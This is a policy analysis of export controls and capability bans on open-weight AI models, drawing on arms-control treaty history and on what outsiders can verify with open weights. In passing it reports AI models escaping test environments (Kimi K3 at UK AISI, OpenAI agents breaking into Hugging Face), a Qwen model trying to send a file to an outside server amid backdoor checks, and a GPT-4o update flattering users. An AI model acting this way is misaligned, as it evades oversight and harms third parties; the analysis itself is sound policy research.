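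Publishing a model's weights probably requires registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register, and an open license lets people anywhere in the world use the weights. ChinaTalk adds that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. But Akin considers the scope of the requirement unsettled.

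Registration is much weaker than a license requirement. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the ministry is collecting data to help it decide what to license. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of open models, have reportedly registered models for open release. If this is correct, the requirement hasn't deterred them from publishing, but it gives officials some warning and a chance to object informally.

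### What Chinese developers released

In July, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* examined a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Two of Reuters' sources said participants had discussed limits on the most advanced models, both open and closed. The limits might apply only to future models, and it wasn't clear whether they would ever take effect.

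Graham Webster, the Stanford researcher who writes the newsletter, suggested two signs to watch for. One was a company releasing only a closed model when it used to publish its best one. The other was evidence that developers had built government-required limits into open models.

Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg on November 17 that Chinese developers were reducing the offensive hacking abilities of their new models after the export proposal. They also reported that Alibaba had launched its latest Qwen flagship, apparently Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights.

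| Developer and model | Release in 2026 | Reported precautions | Weights public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | August | Security reviews and warnings to organizations about vulnerabilities | Yes |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | Reduced offensive cyber ability | Yes |
| Tencent, Hy4 | Early November | Reduced cyber functions | Not stated by Ding and Anderson |
| Alibaba, Qwen4-Max | November 16 | Reduced offensive cyber ability | No |
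| China Telecom, Xing4.1-Preview | By November 29 | None reported | Yes |

Moonshot's release is the most informative. The company published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the draft and the registration requirement came out. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) describes an outside researcher's analysis of published weights, including this model's, which is further evidence that they are available. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model in the world in early December, so it would probably meet the ranking test, and it would meet the size test if it is about as large as Kimi K3. Moonshot therefore seems to have published a model that the draft would cover, after reducing the ability that most worried Chinese officials.

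Xing4.1-Preview is less informative. At 285 billion parameters, it is about a seventh of the size that would require a license, so China Telecom had little reason to hold it back. Its release does show that a state-owned company was still willing to publish weights six weeks after the draft.

Given the timing, the draft probably didn't prompt all of these precautions. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months before the draft, although the July meetings could have influenced that release. Tencent and Moonshot released their models only a few weeks after the announcement. If they filtered hacking material out of their training data, they must have started before the announcement. They could instead have used methods applied after training, which are faster but less durable. Ding and Anderson don't specify which methods the companies used.

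They also don't cite any independent measurement of how far the abilities fell. Outsiders could measure the drop in Moonshot's case by running the same hacking tests on Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, then fine-tuning the newer model to see how quickly the skill came back. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive hacking material from the training data was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, but that no current method could eliminate the risk.

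The companies have said little about their reasons. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough for people to do real harm with them. That safety argument would apply with or without an export rule. Ding and Anderson quote no explanation from Alibaba or Moonshot.

### Other explanations for the same decisions

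Alibaba had already kept its best model closed once, before DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Webster concluded that this was probably a business decision, although observers had wondered at the time whether the government was behind it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all continued to publish their models. Meta's move to closed models had nothing to do with Chinese export rules.

Alibaba's reported precautions also make the draft a less convincing explanation for why it withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. If Alibaba had removed the model's dangerous hacking ability, the ban on attack tools would give it no reason to withhold them. The tests for large models might still apply, but the draft proposes automatic approval for open releases of such models. Alibaba may have doubted that the removal would survive fine-tuning, or that approval would be automatic in practice. The simpler explanation is that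 it expected to earn more by selling access, and it would more likely than not have kept Qwen4-Max closed even without the draft.

The difference between Alibaba and Moonshot also has a plausible commercial explanation. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases bring startups attention, investment and talent. Startups also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, and publishing the weights lets other companies serve them. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can sell access more easily. For these reasons alone, one would expect Alibaba to close its best models sooner than Moonshot.

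Developers also had reasons other than the export draft to reduce their models' hacking ability. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. In early November, China's main economic planning agency announced that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. A company worried about its reputation or the new standards might have taken the same precautions even without the Commerce Ministry's draft.

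Tighter American chip controls and measures against distillation may delay Chinese models, and for a few months a delayed open release can look like a withheld one. Delay could explain why another developer hasn't published a new model since October, but it doesn't explain Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba did launch. But chip shortages can also encourage openness because, as Webster argues, a company that can't serve its own users benefits when others host the model.

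The Chinese government's attitude matters more than any of these, because it can stop a release without a formal rule. Webster infers that officials didn't regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster doesn't think Beijing has settled the tension between these aims. He thinks officials could plausibly turn against open release if hacking threatened Chinese interests. He considers political dissent an unlikely reason, because the government already controls domestic online platforms closely.

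When Moonshot publishes a model, officials may have let the company know that they approved, so the release doesn't necessarily show that Moonshot would publish the model whatever the legal risk. If several Chinese developers suddenly stopped publishing, the cause might be a private government instruction rather than the published rules.

### American measures that put the burden on closed models

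The US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required companies to get a license before exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted published weights, however large the model. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the rule would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved.

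Under this rule, a developer could have avoided the license requirement by publishing its weights, but probably few would have. A company that published a leading model to avoid applying for a license would have given up most of its income from exclusive access. It could instead have kept the weights in the United States and served foreign customers through an API without exporting them. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with most of it, so its effect on releases was never tested.

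The exemption is typical of American export law, which mostly does not restrict published information. China's draft has a similar exemption for technology in the public domain.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted access to closed models more directly when it cited national security and asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the company's most powerful models. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News, mentions the request and reports that the restrictions later ended.

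This kind of measure works only on closed models. Foreign customers who lost access had an obvious reason to consider open models, which they could keep running whatever the US government decided. It is unclear how many switched. Those who did would have gone mainly to other developers, many of them Chinese, because Anthropic had no open version of either model.

Neither American measure shows how the US government would treat a dangerous open model. Webster notes that the leading American developers don't publish their best models, so the government hasn't yet had to decide whether to stop them from doing so.

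### What the cases reveal about capability bans

| Measure | Act restricted | Type of release favored | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft entry on large models | Transferring core technology abroad | API access slightly, and publication over private transfers | Moonshot published its weights and Alibaba didn't |
| China's draft ban on attack tools | Transferring the tool abroad | Models without the ability | Tencent and Moonshot reduced offensive ability |
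| US AI Diffusion Rule | Transferring closed weights abroad | Open weights | Nothing observable before the rule ended |
| US request to Anthropic | Serving foreign users | Other developers' open weights | Anthropic kept its models closed |

A restriction on AI doesn't automatically favor closed models, because in both the American rule and China's draft, the exemptions determined which kind of release was favored. The American rule exempted publication, while China's draft exempts API access completely and publication almost completely.

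But export controls don't ban possession of a model, which is the part of a capability ban that would give developers the strongest reason to hide one. All four measures left Anthropic, Alibaba and everyone else free to train a model with dangerous abilities and keep it. No developer had to choose between giving up a model and concealing it, so the cases provide no evidence on whether a ban on possession would create secret programs.

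The recent restrictions also don't show how the detection gap would affect developers' choices. Selling API access is legal under the draft, so a Chinese developer that does so gains nothing from closed models being harder to inspect. Enforcement of an international ban would differ too, because China's government can give orders to Moonshot, but no international body could do the same to China.

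If the Bloomberg report is accurate, Moonshot was willing to remove some hacking ability to keep publishing. In the payoff model's terms, it seems to have expected a better payoff from removal than from withholding. This evidence comes from one company, and nobody has published a measurement of how much ability it gave up. Moonshot could also have acted for reasons unrelated to the draft. Still, a capability ban might lead some open developers to do the same.

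If China adopts the draft in its current form, researchers could see its effects more easily by comparing models just above the 2 trillion parameter threshold with models just below it. If developers began withholding the larger models while still publishing the smaller ones, the rule would be a likely cause, because commercial motives shouldn't change sharply at that size. A cluster of new open models at 1.9 trillion parameters would also be evidence that developers were responding to the rule, but by making smaller models rather than withholding them.

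## Have states hidden what earlier treaties banned?

Arms treaties offer better evidence than the recent export rules on whether banning possession would create secret programs, because some treaties barred governments from making or keeping certain weapons. But governments had usually developed those weapons in secret long before the treaties, so a hidden program is evidence against a ban only if the ban caused the secrecy or made it worse.

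### Nuclear tests move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, often called the Limited Test Ban Treaty in American sources, on August 5, 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three governments could keep their bombs, design new ones and test them underground, so the treaty resembled a ban on publishing a model's weights more than a ban on possessing the model.

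The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* reprints yearly counts from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Adding them up gives these totals, in which the atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests:

| Country | Atmospheric, through 1963 | Underground, through 1963 | Atmospheric, after 1963 | Underground, after 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
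| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| **Three signatories** | **457** | **136** | **0** | **1,199** |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Testing didn't slow down after the treaty. The signatories averaged about 31 tests a year from 1945 through 1963, a period that includes a voluntary pause of almost three years, and about 41 a year from 1964 through 1992. The National Security Archive (2013) gives a much higher figure, 331, for American atmospheric tests before the treaty. That number probably includes underground tests, because the Archive's Soviet figure of 221 is exactly the sum of the two Soviet columns for the years through 1963.

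The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty caused only part of the move underground. In 1962, the United States already conducted more tests underground (57) than in the atmosphere (39), partly because of fallout. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) quotes a manager of the American tests who remembered waiting up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. The Soviet Union moved underground much more abruptly, from 78 atmospheric tests and one underground test in 1962 to nine underground tests in 1964.

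Outsiders lost a rich source of evidence, the particles scattered by bombs that explode in the open air. These particles carry traces of a bomb's design, and aircraft can collect them thousands of miles away. The USSR Academy of Science's *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshal Islands* (1955) concluded from such particles that the Americans had tested thermonuclear weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the Americans gave the British debris from a 1955 Soviet test, and the British learned the key to hydrogen bomb design from it.

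By August 1963, American analysts had studied debris from 30 of 35 low-yield Soviet tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *Addendum to December 20, 1962, Report of the NSAM 205 Committee*. Most samples were good enough to show roughly how the device worked and how well it performed.

The treaty came close to banning the radioactive debris that rivals could collect as evidence of a test. FAS's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* quotes the clause that forbids an underground explosion if it causes radioactive debris to be present outside the testing country's territory. The clause protected people from fallout, but it also meant that a country in full compliance would leave its rivals no debris to collect. The debris didn't disappear at once, because France and China never signed the treaty and conducted 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980.

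Seismic monitoring replaced some of what outsiders had lost. Seismographs can show that an explosion happened, where, and roughly how large it was, but little about the bomb's design. Negotiators had left underground tests legal partly because they thought seismographs couldn't reliably tell them from earthquakes. In 1958, experts had data from only one fully contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected it no farther than 250 miles (about 400 kilometers) away, then revised the distance to 3,700 kilometers after scientists objected. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody built the global network that the experts had proposed. Because the treaty permitted the tests that were hardest to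 detect, governments had a strong reason to get better at detecting them.

The public learned less than governments did. Underground tests sometimes leaked radioactive debris, and American aircraft and ground stations collected debris from Soviet tests. After a Soviet test in January 1965, Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained to the Soviet ambassador, and newspapers covered the dispute. By the early 1970s, the National Security Archive reports, the two governments were following what an American official called a "gentlemen's agreement" not to publicize leaks. That official counted six Soviet leaks in the previous year. Both governments had their own leaks to play down, and the US government also worried that publicity would turn people against all nuclear testing. So the public may never see evidence that inspectors hold, even when the inspectors and the inspected are rivals.

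The superpowers' underground testing programs were public knowledge, as were their approximate locations. The treaty succeeded as a health measure because it ended atmospheric testing by the countries that had done most of it. But the National Security Archive also argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

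The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is much closer to a ban on possession. Its members promise never to develop, produce or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons program. Its military had worked on such weapons since the 1920s. Soon after signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy director, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height.

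In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military compound in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a weapons plant but couldn't prove it, and some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the official explanation plausible. When Meselson got access to the city in 1992, his team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the compound. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility the same year.

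Western governments learned far more from defectors than from the outbreak. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain in 1989 and described work on antibiotic-resistant plague. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described large-scale production of anthrax and smallpox. Some of Alibek's claims remain disputed, but the two men agreed on the network's existence and general purpose. Without the defectors, Western governments might have underestimated the network for much longer.

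The Soviet program and its secrecy predated the convention, so the convention didn't cause them. It probably made a civilian disguise more valuable, because after 1972 exposing a Soviet weapons plant would also expose a treaty violation. It is less clear whether the treaty contributed to the program's expansion. Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make new weapons possible, and that argument would have been persuasive even without a treaty. The treaty may even have strengthened it, since such weapons would give the Soviet Union a greater advantage if its rivals had given them up.

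The same treaty applied to the United States, also without inspectors. President Nixon had ended offensive work in 1969, and the country destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. Some governments therefore comply without inspections, though the lack of them makes cheating easier for a government that already wants the weapon. It also left the United States unable to prove that it had stopped. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were hiding a program of their own until he toured their former sites in December 1991.

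### Chemical weapons and a treaty with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, also bans possession, but it created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Members declared about 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents, and inspectors watched their destruction. Russia had destroyed about 40,000 tons by 2017, and the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying its own in July 2023.

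The same government that had hidden its biological weapons declared tens of thousands of tons of chemical ones and let foreigners watch as it destroyed them. Inspection probably explains part of the difference in its behavior under the two treaties, but not all of it. The Cold War had also ended, aging nerve agents were dangerous to store and not very useful to an army, and Western governments helped pay for the destruction.

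Russia didn't declare everything. From the 1970s, Soviet chemists had developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the program, helped expose the work in the Russian press in 1992, and the authorities jailed him. Even so, the Novichoks were left out of the treaty's schedules, the lists of chemicals that determine what members must routinely declare. Members added them only in 2019, after someone used one to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The British government blamed Russia for the poisoning and said Russia had produced small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. Russia denied both claims.

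The Novichoks were never legal weapons, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that a government intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on the convention's lists. But inspectors had no routine reason to look for unlisted chemicals. Listing the Novichoks earlier would have meant publishing information about their structure that might have helped others make them. A list of forbidden AI skills could create the same problem if the tests that define a skill also teach people how to produce it.

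A member of the convention that suspects another of undeclared work can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in that member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). No government has ever used this power, so the treaty's success with declared stockpiles gives little evidence of how well inspectors would do against a program that a government had hidden from the start.

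### Why governments turn inspectors away

Few treaties have had strong inspections, which is odd if inspections help this much. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help a rival attack the inspected country or build better weapons against it. If catching cheating requires more access than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one.

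Their formal model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state complies only if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

*λ* is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a round that fails. The other side learns of a successful round anyway, because the new weapon is useful in bargaining only if the rival knows about it. *S* is what the two sides together gain from the agreement, *G* is how much better off the cheater is getting the weapon than being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of the work.

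With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 50 and *k* = 1, a detection rate of 33% is enough to deter cheating if a round of secret work has a 10% chance of success. If the chance is 20%, the detection rate has to be at least 88%. A state that can build a forbidden weapon quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring, which is more likely to expose its other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman find that monitoring could always support a deal if it exposed nothing except cheating. Their historical cases examine what other information it exposed. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have told the United States how to reach him while it was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors at these sites, and American officials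 took this as a sign that it still had weapons, although it had none by then.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They never agreed on limits for aircraft or armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so verification would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how weak its defenses were.

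The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. The Americans first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty limited access to production sites and used a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

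Coe and Vaynman chose three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off clearly mattered in some important cases, but it is harder to show that it was decisive. They argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the war would have been avoided, but Washington had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone. The biological weapons treaty provides some independent support for their argument. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty, partly because inspectors might learn about American biodefense work and companies' trade secrets.

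### When scientists stop publishing

The closest precedent for withdrawing open AI models predates these treaties. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and scientists published roughly a hundred papers on it the following year. In 1940, Leo Szilard and others persuaded American physicists to start withholding their results, voluntarily at first, so that Germany couldn't use them.

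Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to his work on fission. He found that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on the subject, concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

Flyorov's inference was correct, but it probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. In 1941, Soviet spies had obtained British reports on a possible bomb. According to *Soviet atomic bomb project* (2023), the early Soviet effort consisted largely of gathering intelligence from spies inside the American project. Flyorov could tell from the silence that the Americans thought the work was important, but he learned nothing technical from it, such as how far they had got or which methods had failed.

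Silence is strong evidence of concealment only if innocent people would probably have kept publishing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer has a forbidden capability, and is sure that such a developer would stop releasing weights. If only 5% of innocent developers would stop, a sudden halt raises the observer's estimate to 69%. If half of them would stop anyway for commercial reasons, the estimate rises to only 18%. Flyorov's case was like the first, since physicists in 1940 had strong professional reasons to publish an exciting result. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max is more like the second.

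A capability ban could weaken the signal further. If many cautious developers stopped publishing to avoid legal trouble, a developer that stopped to hide banned work would no longer stand out. A company that had always released its best models and earned little from selling access would still be worth investigating if it stopped releasing them. Scher notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already analyzes published research for its nuclear safeguards work.

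### Where the comparison with AI weights breaks down

Training a leading model is somewhat like building a battleship. It takes months and thousands of specialized chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Storing the trained model is more like keeping a vial of anthrax, because the weights fit on a few disks and anyone who has them can make another copy. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles. Inspectors could weigh Russia's nerve agents and watch workers destroy them, but watching a company delete a model's weights wouldn't rule out other copies.

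Because models can be copied, Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is also harsher for closed models. An inspector who leaves with a model's weights has the entire product, whereas a visitor to a missile factory may learn only some useful hints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that depends on close monitoring, and concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. For an open model the trade-off almost disappears, because the weights are already public. A ban that discouraged open release would therefore push developers toward models that are riskier for them to have inspected.

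The weapons treaties show how governments behaved when the work was already secret, so they can't show whether a ban turns open work into closed work. The Soviet Union, for example, was not deciding whether to publish its plague strains. Fission physicists did move from open to secret research, but because of a war rather than a ban. AI developers also have more to gain from staying open than weapons programs did. Moonshot could reduce a model's hacking ability and still attract users with its other abilities, while Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, had no harmless version of a plague weapon to release.

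## What public evidence would disappear with open weights?

If a capability ban discourages developers from publishing weights, outsiders will probably learn less about what AI models can do. Supporters of open release consider this a serious drawback. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that many other technology companies also signed, argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Many signatories build on open models or sell the computing power to run them, so they have a commercial interest in the argument, but it could still be right.

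People can read some public evidence but can't check it, such as a developer's report on its own model. They can check other evidence by running the model themselves. Open weights matter mainly for the evidence people can check:

| Evidence | Open weights | Closed but sold | Internal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own test results | Often published | Often published | Sometimes published |
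| Outsiders' tests of ordinary answers | Anyone with enough computing power | Any customer, within the developer's terms | None without an invitation |
| Repeat tests on an identical copy | Possible indefinitely | Possible only while the developer keeps the model unchanged | None without an invitation |
| Fine-tuning to find the worst case | Anyone with enough computing power | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning | None without an invitation |
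| Study of internal workings | Anyone with enough computing power | The developer and people it invites | The developer and people it invites |
| Size and design | Anyone can check | The developer's word or outside estimates | The developer's word, if it gives any |
| Records of how people use the model | No central record | The developer has them and may publish some | The developer has them |

Open release does worse in the last row because nobody can monitor every copy of an open model. Evidence about actual use is therefore often better for closed models.

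### What outsiders can do with weights

On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing. According to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, on a system with no internet connection. The behavior occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions. Cohere, which sells models that compete with Qwen, couldn't say whether the behavior was deliberate.

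If a model does something once in 100,000 actions, a tester needs about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it. A customer could buy that many through an API, but couldn't disconnect the model from the developer's servers to see what it would try to do.

Critics said Cohere had steered the model by giving it the start of a network command to complete, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server*. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without this help, and it published its raw records and a script for repeating the test.

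*Closing in on Mythos 5*, a November newsletter by Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that other companies then reproduced the behavior. One of them, the security company Zenity Labs, looked for a trigger that would suggest a deliberate backdoor and didn't find a clear one. None of the companies ruled out a backdoor, but each thought an accident was more likely. The likely explanation, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server*, is that Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its servers. Without the weights, the public would mostly have had to take the word of either Alibaba or a competitor.

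Developers can also withdraw closed models after outsiders have tested them. Casper and colleagues describe how outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which protected users but meant outsiders could no longer repeat the tests on the withdrawn update.

The same weights can still produce different test results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model about 21% on ExploitBench, a public test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's later joint report with UK AISI gives the same model 24%, probably because the settings or software around the model changed.

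The choice of questions matters even more. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing attacks. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the model refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A third lab could test the same model to investigate the difference, but it would have to write its own questions because CAISI keeps its safeguard tests private.

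**Fine-tuning to find the worst case.** Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The modified model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3. Casper and colleagues cite the study for its finding that one way of filtering the model's training data had been ineffective. OpenAI could do this study without publishing the weights, but outsiders could repeat it only after the release.

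Government evaluators have used this advantage less than one might expect. CAISI had GLM-5.2 on its own servers but didn't test any version with the trained-in refusals removed. AISI didn't tune the open models it tested either. In these evaluations, both used the weights mainly as a stable private copy of the model.

According to Colville, Moonshot claims that removing dangerous material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's hacking ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on Moonshot's internal hacking benchmark, compared with 33 for its predecessor. With the weights, outsiders could fine-tune the model to see whether the removed skills come back, but they probably couldn't check the 9.5-point figure, because they would need an unfiltered version for comparison.

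They can measure the ability that remains. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models on its hacking tests and found that the model refused no questions on safety grounds.

**Studying internal workings.** In 2025 the research company Goodfire trained tools to break the internal activity of DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, into parts people can label. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of independent research that the model's release made possible. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work also requires weights. Such research might eventually reveal abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests, but it isn't reliable enough to replace those tests. Closed developers publish similar studies of their own models, but outsiders can't repeat them.

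ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and that its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes. These figures agree, since the format stores each parameter in two bytes. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and check whether Moonshot replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate different parts of a text to one another, with a design that uses fewer computing resources.

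Open weights would help outsiders check compliance with a size limit, such as the 2 trillion parameters in China's draft export rules. But the weights alone wouldn't establish whether a developer had exceeded a limit on training compute, because they don't directly show how much data the developer used.

### What the public learns about closed models

The highest capabilities known in 2026 first appeared in closed models. AISI tested two of them in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and says they showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured. The most capable models in its tests have consistently been closed.

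In December, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, in which the models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Both succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

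The attack was easier than a real one would be because the network had automated defenses but no security staff, and because a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, this is stronger public evidence of dangerous hacking ability than anyone has published about an open model.

But the public can't reproduce this result, because AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, which ordinary customers can't do. If OpenAI stopped giving AISI this access, similar findings would probably stop too. Researchers who have a model's open weights can keep testing it without the developer's cooperation.

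Other evidence about closed models needs less cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, long reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit, estimates the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long they take a human.

Outsiders can also run their own tests through an API. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security compared two Chinese open models with five closed ones from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security built new web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each, so no model could have seen them in training, and ran each model three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities in every run. The best closed model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 86%.

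That result shows that a small company can produce useful evidence about closed models when the developers sell access. It doesn't show that open models are better at hacking in general, because A Security used the models inside its own attack software and didn't include any Anthropic models.

Incidents also provide evidence, sometimes against a developer's wishes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the public first heard about it from Hugging Face. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public might have learned nothing until OpenAI chose to publish.

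Open weights are not the main source of public evidence about the most advanced AI capabilities. If every developer had withheld its weights in 2026, the public would still have learned that AI models could break into a well-defended simulated network.

The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) anticipated this in 2024. Its *Recommendations* describe the abilities of closed models as good indicators of what open models may later do. The agency wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading closed model and its appearance in an open one. Officials could use that time to act before anyone published weights, which can't be recalled. NTIA also recommended that the government encourage, and where appropriate require, audits of closed models that are more capable than open ones.

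The same document advised against prohibiting the release of weights at that time, partly because a prohibition "would limit the crucial evidence-gathering necessary". The two positions are compatible because tests of a closed model can indicate that a capability is coming, but can't show how well a particular open model's safeguards survive fine-tuning or whether filtering its training data removed the capability. Tests of closed models also only forecast what open models will be able to do. AISI could tell that GLM-5.2 had reached the level of closed models four months older because it could test both.

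### What foreigners can check about Chinese models

Open weights matter more as evidence when evaluators from outside China test a Chinese developer's model. American developers have helped British and American evaluators test leading American models with their outer safeguards disabled. The evaluators' reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mention no similar help from a Chinese developer.

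The DeepSeek evaluation shows how much independent test results can differ from a developer's own. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, based on nine benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance. On a public science test, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, CAISI's private software test, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can choose which results to publish, and public test questions may have been in the models' training data.

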